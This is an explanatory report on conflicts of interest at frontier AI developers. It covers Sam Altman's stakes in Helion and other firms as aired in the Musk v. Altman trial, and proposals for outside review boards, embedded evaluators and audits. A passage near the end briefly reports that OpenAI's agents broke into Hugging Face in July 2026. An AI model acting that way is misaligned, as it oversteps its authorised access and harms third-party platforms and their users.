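# Outside boards that review conflicts of interest before a frontier AI developer acts

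## Conflicts of interest at frontier AI developers and how they are handled now

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their leaders decide when a model is safe enough to release, which suppliers to pay, and where to put billions of dollars of investors' money. Sometimes those leaders, or the company as a whole, would profit more from one decision than another. One proposed safeguard is a review board, a standing body of outsiders that examines specified decisions before the company acts on them and can block them.

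Frontier AI developers still handle most conflicts of interest the way any company does. The conflicted person discloses the interest and withdraws from the decision, and colleagues vote on it. The fullest public record of how well this works at a frontier developer concerns Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose outside investments became evidence in a federal trial in May 2026.

### Who decides in a company, and on whose behalf

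In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The directors appoint the chief executive and other officers, approve the largest transactions, and can dismiss the officers. The officers handle almost everything else. Start-ups differ slightly because, as Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), the venture capital firms that fund them usually ask for board seats and buy preferred shares, which often carry a veto over major steps.

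Frontier developers bend it further. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which since October 2025 has been a public benefit corporation: a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic made public the prospectus for its stock-market listing in October 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the share structure gives public shareholders no voice in how the company runs, so they will have to trust its seven founders. (Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake that elects and removes directors.)

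Whatever the company's structure, its directors and officers owe it a duty of loyalty, which means they must use their position for the company's benefit and not their own. A decision-maker has a personal conflict of interest when they stand to gain privately from a decision made for the company. Having a conflict does not imply wrongdoing. For example, a chief executive who owns a third of a power company has a conflict when his employer is choosing an electricity supplier, even if that power company offers the lowest price.

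An institutional conflict of interest arises when a company's commercial interest pulls against a duty it has accepted, such as a safety mission, whether or not any individual stands to gain. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, gave an example in video testimony reported by Local News Matters (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft had created a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release, and Toner learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without that board's approval. Her concern grew in November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo came out with no review and Altman told the directors that it did not need one. The model may not have needed a review, but a company eager to ship a product is badly placed to judge that, even if everyone involved is honest and owns no shares.

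Selling shares to the public adds to the commercial pressure. A commentator in Fortune (2026) called the tension between OpenAI's shareholder returns and its charitable obligations inevitable, and predicted that ordinary investors would bear the cost of the legal consequences. Anthropic's prospectus reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and also warns, among nearly 100 pages of risk factors, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society".

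### The usual remedies

Disclosure means that a person with a conflict tells the board what they stand to gain, and recusal means that they withdraw from the decision. Both are normally expected in a related-party transaction, which is a deal between the company and an insider or a business in which an insider has a stake. Directors with nothing to gain then vote on the deal. If those directors were properly informed, company law gives the deal some protection from later challenge.

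All of this happens inside the company. Outsiders can also review its decisions, but they differ in when they do so and whether the company has to obey them. An adviser may see a decision before the company acts, but the company can ignore the advice. An auditor who examines the decision a year later can expose a bad deal and perhaps deter the next one, but by then the money has gone or the model is in use. A court can bind the company, but usually also after the event and only if somebody sues in time. Under binding pre-action review, the company may not proceed until the reviewers have finished, and it is legally obliged to follow their decision.

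An independent director has no disqualifying tie to management but is still a member of the company's own board. Independent directors hold no stake in the chief executive's other ventures and can judge them impartially, so they are a sensible safeguard against personal conflicts of interest. They are a much weaker safeguard against institutional conflicts, because they owe loyalty to the company, share responsibility for its results, and have the same reason as every other director to want the revenue.

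Even the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has little separation from the company. Bret Taylor chairs both the company's board and the OpenAI Foundation, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general secured terms requiring at least two Foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year, including the chair of the committee that reviews model safety (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This adds some separation, but both would still be directors of an OpenAI body, and a review board as defined here would have no such members.

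### Altman's investments and the Helion proposal

Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator before he became OpenAI's chief executive, and he built a private portfolio of hundreds of young companies. The main account of how this portfolio overlapped with OpenAI's business is an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Mint and based largely on unnamed sources familiar with the events.

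Altman's position is unusual. Listed companies typically bar their top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in company shares, so that they gain when the company does. Altman drew a salary of $66,000 in 2024 and holds no direct equity in OpenAI, although he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, as Bloomberg reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2021 he put $375 million into Helion Energy, which is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant, and he put another $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which works on lengthening human life. He said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024) that the two investments took "all my liquid net worth".

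Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both had a financial interest in Helion. The directors knew this, and neither man voted on a proposed large energy agreement with the company. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, said at the trial that the proposal nonetheless seemed "super out of left field" compared with the other deals the board had considered, and called it a "major bet on a speculative technology".

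In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. His investments were part of the reason. According to the Journal, some of the directors felt that without fuller disclosure of his start-up holdings they could not understand how he might benefit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. This is compatible with Zilis's account, since a director can know about one stake and know little about the several hundred others. Toner testified to wider grounds, a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight", so it would be wrong to treat the firing as a verdict on Helion. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave, Fan and Nguyen recount, and within five days Altman was back under a largely new board.

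The new board said it had created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, and it adopted a stronger conflict policy. The Journal reported that the board never disclosed the policy's details. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the policy bars an executive from proposing a deal with his own company or only from voting on one.

Such deals continued to come up. OpenAI and Helion signed a first agreement on future energy supply in 2024. Altman later reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in a Helion funding round at a valuation of about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in the previous round, announced in January 2025. Helion expected the new round to reach $1 billion. It had missed its own 2024 deadline for a machine that produces more electricity than it consumes.

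Altman confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of Helion, a holding worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, as GeekWire reported from the trial. OpenAI would have paid $500 million for between one and two per cent of Helion. If Altman's holding had risen in line with the valuation, it would have been worth more than $10 billion, a gain of about $9 billion on paper. Nobody could sell a third of such a company at the price set by one funding round, but his private interest was still many times larger than OpenAI's proposed investment.

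OpenAI refused the investment. But it made another deal with Helion that gives OpenAI the right to buy as much as 50 gigawatts of electricity by 2035, and Helion has cited that contract in talks with investors. According to the Journal, Helion then reduced the amount it sought to raise to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, with Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, set to lead. At that valuation, the same scaling puts Altman's stake at around $4.5 billion, so he may still gain substantially, partly because of a contract that OpenAI signed.

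### What recusal covered

The trial arose from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed a charity for their own enrichment. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. On 12 May 2026 his lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Together they were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Most of that was in Helion, followed by the payments company Stripe at $633 million and Retro Biosciences at $258 million. The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict, since Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was worth $3.2 million.

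The table sets out the dealings for which some account of Altman's own part exists.

| Company | Altman's interest | Dealing with OpenAI | His part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | About one third, worth some $1.7 billion | Energy agreements in 2024 and 2026; OpenAI refused a $500 million investment | Suggested the relationship in 2022 and reportedly proposed the investment; recused from the deals | Reuters, Mint |
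| Reddit | Over $600 million at its 2024 listing; he had sold by the end of 2025 | Data deal of about $200 million, May 2024 | Joined the negotiations at the board's request; the board was to approve final terms | Reuters, GeekWire |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | A stake through his family office | Talks about OpenAI buying or controlling it, which ended; later talks on launches | Reportedly made the approach | Mint |
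| Merge Labs (brain-computer interfaces) | No equity, according to his spokesperson | Investment by OpenAI, announced January 2026 | Helped found it and sits on its board | Mint |

Altman did not sign the 2024 Helion agreement, and he testified that he was "recused from it on both sides". When Molo asked what recusal meant, he said that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This is narrower than what most people would understand by the word. Under Altman's definition, a conflicted executive could propose a deal, argue for it, assign staff to it and discuss a price before the decision to proceed, and still count as recused.

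OpenAI's strongest reply is that when Altman, its chief executive, asked for half a billion dollars for a company he partly owns, it turned him down, as a company with a working conflict policy should. The evidence that he disclosed his interest in the earlier proposal and did not vote on it comes from Zilis, whose personal ties are to Musk. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to a second Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Altman gave up his seat on Helion's board in March 2026, when the two companies began to explore working together at scale, and he told the court that OpenAI has never bought any power from Helion. He said the Reddit deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board wanted him in the room because he had the most context. He said others were also there, and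 called the arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal". A rule that excluded the best-informed person might have cost OpenAI money. Tech Brew reported that his lawyers dismissed the cross-examination as "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

OpenAI also has a clear business reason to talk to energy companies. Altman said that "a huge percentage" of his time there goes into securing energy and computing power. A chief executive in that position would probably have looked at fusion even if he had no money invested in it.

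How the refusal came about is not public, so it is unclear how much it proves. The audit committee may have stopped the deal on principle. Or the finance staff may have found the price absurd, or the company, which had recently told employees to cut back on side projects, may have been short of cash for them. If a merely decent proposal would have gone through, the policy did less to stop the deal than the refusal suggests.

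The Journal's account gives some reason to worry about the earlier stages. The request unnerved some of the employees who heard about it, and staff who were considering it doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some of them stayed out of the internal Slack channel for discussing the investment for fear that their comments might end up in court. Even when an executive is recused from the vote, his subordinates still know who proposed the deal, what he stands to gain, and who will be running the company next year. If the doubters keep quiet, the directors who vote in his place will have a file that is more favourable to the deal than the staff's real opinion.

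When a chief executive steps aside because of a conflict of interest, the person who takes over may have the same conflict. At OpenAI, the natural deputy is Brockman, its president, who had an interest in Helion himself. It came out during the trial that he also holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

Some conflicts arise in deals that OpenAI never votes on, so no one has a vote to withdraw from. While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to join Helion's funding round, according to a person familiar with the discussions. SoftBank did so, and SoftBank's chief executive handled the matter personally. OpenAI was not a party to the Helion deal and had nothing to approve. But an investor who wants good terms from OpenAI has a reason to agree to its chief executive's other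 requests. To cover such cases, a conflict-of-interest rule would have to apply to what executives ask of OpenAI's investors and suppliers for their own benefit, as well as to the contracts OpenAI signs.

### The inquiries and the verdict

The reporting and the trial drew politicians' attention. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman as part of an investigation into nonprofit money that flows into start-ups (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He was concerned that this money might inflate the value of companies in which an executive holds an interest. He asked Altman to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee from a responsible officer and all documents since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's conflict policies. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from the Los Angeles Times about the request (*Oversight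 chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*, 2026).

Four days after Comer's letter, ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" (West Virginia Attorney General, *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*). They argued that state pensions would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once the company went public and its shares entered the pooled funds those pensions buy (Bloomberg Law, *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*, 2026). They wanted executives' conflicts and transactions made public before that happened. They added that Altman's finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he owns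 no direct share of the company. The SEC declined to comment.

Both letters cite the Journal, so they don't independently confirm the $500 million proposal. The evidence for it is still the Journal's unnamed sources, whereas the list of holdings and Altman's definition of recusal came out in court. The politics are another reason for some caution, since all ten attorneys general are Republicans, Comer had supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency, and Musk's critics say that he and other rivals are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. But Altman is also an ally of President Trump, which complicates that account. A request to see a conflict policy is reasonable whoever makes it.

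The lawsuit ended on 18 May without a decision on whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duty, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. After about 90 minutes, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, as Gold and Delouya reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (2026). The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact.

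The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI handled conflicts properly, but the case does show the weakness of relying on courts. Musk's request to remove Altman failed because of when he filed it, after three weeks of evidence, and most of what the public knows about the nine holdings came out only because a wealthy competitor was willing to pay for a trial.

OpenAI's stock market listing should have been the next source of information, because a company that goes public files a registration document, the S-1, describing its finances and its insiders' conflicts. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft and had not decided on timing, Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). It then postponed the listing. Brockman later told a conference that he thought the company would be ready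 to go public in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*, a Russian report citing Reuters. Investors will not get the disclosure that the attorneys general asked for until OpenAI files publicly.

### Common owners and investor-suppliers

Altman is one of several shareholders in Helion and one of several officers at OpenAI, and others at OpenAI could refuse him. Musk's conflict is harder to handle. By May 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company he leads, had bought xAI, which he founded. A high price favours xAI's owners and a low one favours SpaceX's, and Musk's own gain depends on how much of each he holds. He could recuse himself from setting the price, but the people who set it would still work for him and would have to choose between two of his interests. The conflict soon affected outside shareholders too, because SpaceX raised about $86 billion from the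 public in June.

While Zilis was on OpenAI's board, she had a tie to Musk that would not appear in a list of shareholdings. She worked for him at SpaceX, Tesla and Neuralink, and had children with him while she was a director of OpenAI. The two had agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, only after a media outlet warned her that it was about to publish the news. The board considered the matter and let her stay. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk while she was a director.

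Suppliers who also invest in a developer create another kind of conflict. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, $30 billion came from Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and $50 billion from Amazon, which rents out computing power. OpenAI has $1.15 trillion in long-term infrastructure commitments, so it may pay a great deal of money back to these suppliers. In an earlier example, Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and had earned $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership by March 2025, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

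Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. If OpenAI pays Microsoft one dollar more than a fair price for computing, Microsoft gains the dollar as seller and loses about 27 cents as part-owner, a net gain of about 73 cents before tax. Nvidia's $30 billion bought about 3.5 per cent of OpenAI at the price of the March round, so on that stake alone Nvidia would lose less than four cents of each dollar OpenAI overpaid it. Owning shares in a customer therefore gives a supplier little reason to keep its prices down, and any influence that comes with the shares may help it win the order.

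These arrangements can also benefit the developer, because chips and data centres are scarce and a supplier with a stake in the developer has a reason to keep it supplied. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity that OpenAI formed with Microsoft, which had created great value for the nonprofit, as CBS News reported in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A particular computing contract may still be unfair, and recusal does little to address that. The officers who negotiate and sign it may own nothing in the supplier, so a policy written for executives with outside stakes would not require a review of the contract.

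## The boards that have been proposed and who would sit on them

A board needs four features to deal properly with conflicts of interest: members from outside the company, binding decisions, review before the company acts, and a remit that includes both personal and institutional conflicts. It could examine a supplier's contract even if no officer of the developer owned shares in the supplier, provided its remit covered such contracts. None of the main proposals combines all four features. They were written mostly out of concern about dangerous models, and they contain little about who stands to profit from a decision.

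### Proposals for a standing board

The most detailed guide, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), sets out the options for five choices a company has to make: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. The paper discusses how each option would affect the board's ability to reduce risk but doesn't recommend a single design.

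Schuett and colleagues list six possible responsibilities for the board. It could advise the directors, oversee model releases and research publications, help to assess risks, review the company's overall risk management, interpret the company's ethical principles, or take reports from whistleblowers. A board that oversees releases could review a deployment before it happens and, with enough power, delay or veto it. Institutional conflicts come up mainly in the advisory role, where the board would counsel the directors on commercial strategy, partnerships, fundraising and mergers. Schuett and colleagues worry that the pursuit of revenue in these areas may lead a company to cut corners on safety or drift from its mission. But an adviser usually can't force the directors to follow its advice. The list does not include reviewing deals between the company and its own executives.

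The main choice of legal form is between an external and an internal board. An external board is a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit, and its contract with the company can make its decisions binding. It could serve several developers and build up expertise. An internal board consists of employees, who know how the company works and learn sooner what is happening there. However, senior management can disband it, and its members have little protection if they give unwelcome advice. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board, because it would weaken their control.

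A board that needs a very high majority or quorum may be unable to adopt decisions. Such a deadlock stops the deal if the charter requires the board's approval, but lets it through if the board has to vote to object. A board that meets only at the company's request cannot respond to an emergency.

The board also needs money and information. An external board sees public information and whatever the company shares, and the company can withhold documents, send them late or bury the important page in a long file. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to cross-check several sources, and they expect internal auditors and outside assurance firms to be the most objective. A board that read only OpenAI's file on the Helion investment might never have learned of the staff's doubts.

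Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, are more prescriptive. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, so they are recommending a version of their own institution. They want frontier developers to consider independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. At a minimum, such a body would have:

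- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms (ending in different years, so that nobody can replace the whole board at once);
- protection from removal except for cause, which means for misconduct and not for an unwelcome vote;
- a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, and a duty to act;
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both.

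They also want the body to apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. These could come from a charter the company has committed to, or from international human rights law, which the Oversight Board uses. Human rights law offers little help in judging whether the price of a stake in Helion is fair, so a board reviewing such deals would also need a written test of fairness.

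Yoshino and Lemos want accountability before a catastrophe, but they do not specify that a company must wait for the body's ruling before acting. That gap is tolerable at Meta, which can restore a deleted post, but a developer cannot so easily undo a merger or recover money it has spent.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes giving safety staff at frontier developers protections like those of American independent agencies. Agencies such as the Federal Reserve can resist a president because he cannot freely dismiss their leaders or cut off their money. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on government securities. Caputo's main example of safety staff is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that considers evidence of dangerous capabilities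 and recommends safeguards. When he wrote, OpenAI's chief executive chose its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the company's framework did not protect members from removal. The directors therefore relied on the chief executive's own appointees for the information they needed to check him. Caputo proposes that the directors ratify the appointments, that members gain protection from removal, and that the company set aside money for their work that does not depend on its growth.

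These people would still be employees, and the directors would keep the final veto, so Caputo's proposal includes no outside members and doesn't let the protected group make binding decisions. But it addresses a problem that an outside board would also have, since outsiders learn only what the staff tell them. An outside board would probably work better if protected employees could report to it. Caputo acknowledges that courts had grown more hostile to independent agencies since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a Supreme Court case about a consumer-finance regulator, but those cases concern the president's constitutional powers and don't prevent a company from limiting its own chief executive.

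### Bodies that inspect but do not decide

Frontier developers have been more willing to give outsiders access than decision-making power. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working within the company with access to much of what its employees see. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and one person familiar with the talks said that they had progressed by 8 October.

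Anthropic published its terms a week later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

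Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme look stronger than it is, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change course, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI's agreements are mostly more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Transluce, a research nonprofit, detailed its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions.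 Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment, and it will report which of its requests OpenAI declined. The complete findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a release.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. He welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) went further and argued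 that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of its content. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Embedded evaluators improve on the older practice of testing a model shortly before its public release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. A review board that only approved public releases would have missed it too.

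*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this kind of inspection a profession. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from the lowest, at which auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, to the highest, at which they can rule out significant deception. The highest level is not yet feasible. Auditors would examine how a developer makes safety decisions and report on those decisions, but would not make them. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the audits.

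*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise several private bodies to review developers. A developer could choose to submit to one of them, and if that body found that it met a heightened standard of care, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. These reviewers would have more leverage than embedded evaluators, who cannot offer a developer a financial reason to satisfy them. But the body would certify the developer's practices in general, and Ball's main concern is physical harm and loss of property, so the body would probably not review a bad deal with an insider.

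President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that tests them, and an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from both the team and the auditor or evaluator, and ensure that the company fixes the problems. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review pointed out that the one-page text does not define an independent auditor, require publication of the results, or specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Because the committee members would be directors of the company, they would be as weak against institutional conflicts as any other independent directors.

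The table compares the proposals on the four features.

| Proposal | Members from outside | Binding decisions | Review before action | Conflicts of interest in remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Optional | Optional, by contract | Optional, for releases and publications | Advice on commercial pressure; no review of executives' private interests |
| Yoshino and Lemos | Yes | Yes, alongside separate advice | Not specified | Only where a decision conflicts with the company's stated values |
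| Caputo | No, protected employees | No, the directors keep the veto | Yes, for dangerous capabilities | Protects safety work from the profit motive; no review of private interests |
| Ball | Yes | No, developers opt in to certification | Covers general practices, not single decisions | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes | No | A new release can prompt an audit, but the company need not wait | Looks at how the company makes safety decisions; no review of private interests |
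| Embedded evaluators | Yes | No | Access during development, but the company need not wait | No |
| White House accord | Auditors yes, committee no | No | Controls during training and deployment, but no duty to wait | No |

A developer could assemble a board with all four features by taking the external, contract-based form from Schuett and colleagues' menu and the protections from Yoshino and Lemos's list, promising to wait for the board's ruling, and adding related-party transactions and large supplier contracts to the board's remit. None of the seven offers a model for that addition to the remit.

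### Choosing the members

Experts can follow the evidence, and Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. A board that handles conflicts of interest also needs someone who can value a private company or tell whether a price for computing power is fair. Representatives of affected groups may notice harms that specialists overlook, and including them gives people outside the industry more reason to accept the board's decisions. This is why Yoshino and Lemos insist on members from different regions and cultures. But it is hard to say who could represent everyone a frontier model might affect. Schuett and colleagues mention a useful compromise, in which some members advise without a vote and outside experts vote on a single question. That would suit a board that rules on both model releases and insider deals, since few people are qualified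 to judge both.

Senior members can more easily get information from management and have their views heard. Celebrities mainly help with publicity. A controversial choice can end the project, as happened with Google's advisory council. Most boards have between 10 and 20 members. Small boards reach agreement more easily, but a member with a conflict of interest has more influence on them because each vote counts for more.

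The company's own directors can appoint the first members, which is quick and makes management more likely to listen to them. A separate formation committee takes longer but has more time to check candidates, and Schuett and colleagues think it will often be the better choice. They would let the board choose later members itself, because otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction. Yoshino and Lemos agree. Members might pick people like themselves, but open public nominations would reduce this risk. Caputo's method, in which directors ratify the appointments, would be an improvement for an internal group. It is too weak for a board that reviews the chief executive's own deals, because a chief executive who proposes the candidates could still get friends appointed even if the directors reject the worst choices.

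Who appoints members and how long they serve have to be considered together. On a board of nine with staggered three-year terms, three seats fall vacant every year, so whoever fills them controls a majority after two rounds. If the company makes the appointments, staggering delays company control but doesn't prevent it. Fourteen-year terms like those of the Federal Reserve's governors would delay it much longer, but a member finishing such a term today would have taken office before OpenAI existed. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Renewal keeps experienced people, but a member who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. A single term of five or six years would avoid that problem and still give members time to learn the job.

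Schuett and colleagues would allow a member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of how the member decided a case. An easier procedure would help remove members who are lazy or out of their depth, but the company could also use it against members it finds inconvenient. The charter should also specify who judges whether there is cause, because the rule would give members little protection if the company made that judgment.

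Unpaid members have no income to lose by refusing a request, but they can rarely give the board much time. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, that came to $15,000 before travel expenses. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums for part-time work. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, none of the existing external boards seemed to require full-time work. A board that has to examine a release or a billion-dollar contract at short notice needs people who can drop other work, so it will have to pay them properly.

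The source of the money matters as much as the amount. A company that pays the board directly can threaten to stop. Meta instead funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the board. Yoshino and Lemos want the funding to be irrevocable. Schuett and colleagues rule out state funding and consider philanthropists the only plausible source other than the company. A donor would free the board from the company's influence, but one who had invested in the developer or a competitor would bring a new conflict of interest.

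The members will have conflicts of their own. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally, which is a reasonable start. Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. A ban on owning any shares may become impractical once developers are listed, because ordinary pension funds will hold them, so the rule should probably cover direct holdings but not broad funds. Schuett and colleagues require conflicted members to abstain from voting. Those members should also leave the discussion, or the board will repeat the narrow recusal that Altman described in court.

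Shareholdings are the most visible problem, but an assessor that holds no shares in a developer still has a reason to be agreeable if it might one day sell itself to that developer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned it down. Working for several developers would make a reviewer less dependent on any one of them, which Schuett and colleagues count among the advantages of an external board. But the companies fear that reviewers would pass secrets from one developer to another. Reuters reported that one measure discussed in the October negotiations would have barred an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

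### The case against an outside veto

The main reason to give outsiders a veto is that a company can ignore advice when the most money is at stake. Schuett and colleagues expect boards with binding powers to be more effective and to show a more credible commitment to safety. Advisers without a veto can still publish their objections or resign, though each can resign only once, and employees may threaten to leave in support. This pressure works only if the company cares more about its reputation or its staff than about the money.

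One objection is that nobody elected the board, and the protections that make its members independent of the company also leave them answerable to no one else. Caputo wants stronger checks inside developers but still thinks democratic oversight through government is the better way to protect the public. Schuett and colleagues accept that a powerful board would itself need oversight, and suggest a central organisation that oversees several boards. Yoshino and Lemos rely on openness, since the public can criticise a board that publishes its reasons and applies standards that others have accepted. Ball's scheme answers the objection better because an elected government would authorise and oversee the private bodies.

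Nobody elected the chief executive either, and a veto only lets a board stop things, though blocking a useful model still harms the people who would have benefited from it. The objection that nobody elected the board is strongest when the board decides how much risk the public should bear, and weak when the question is whether OpenAI should invest in Helion.

Outsiders may also know too little. Relevant expertise is scarce, and part-time members may manage no more than a sanity check. Even specialists struggle. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A board can commission audits and hire experts, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, but this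 may only repeat work the company has already paid for. Insider deals are easier to review. The board needs the contract, an independent valuation and an honest account of who gains, and many lawyers and accountants have done such work.

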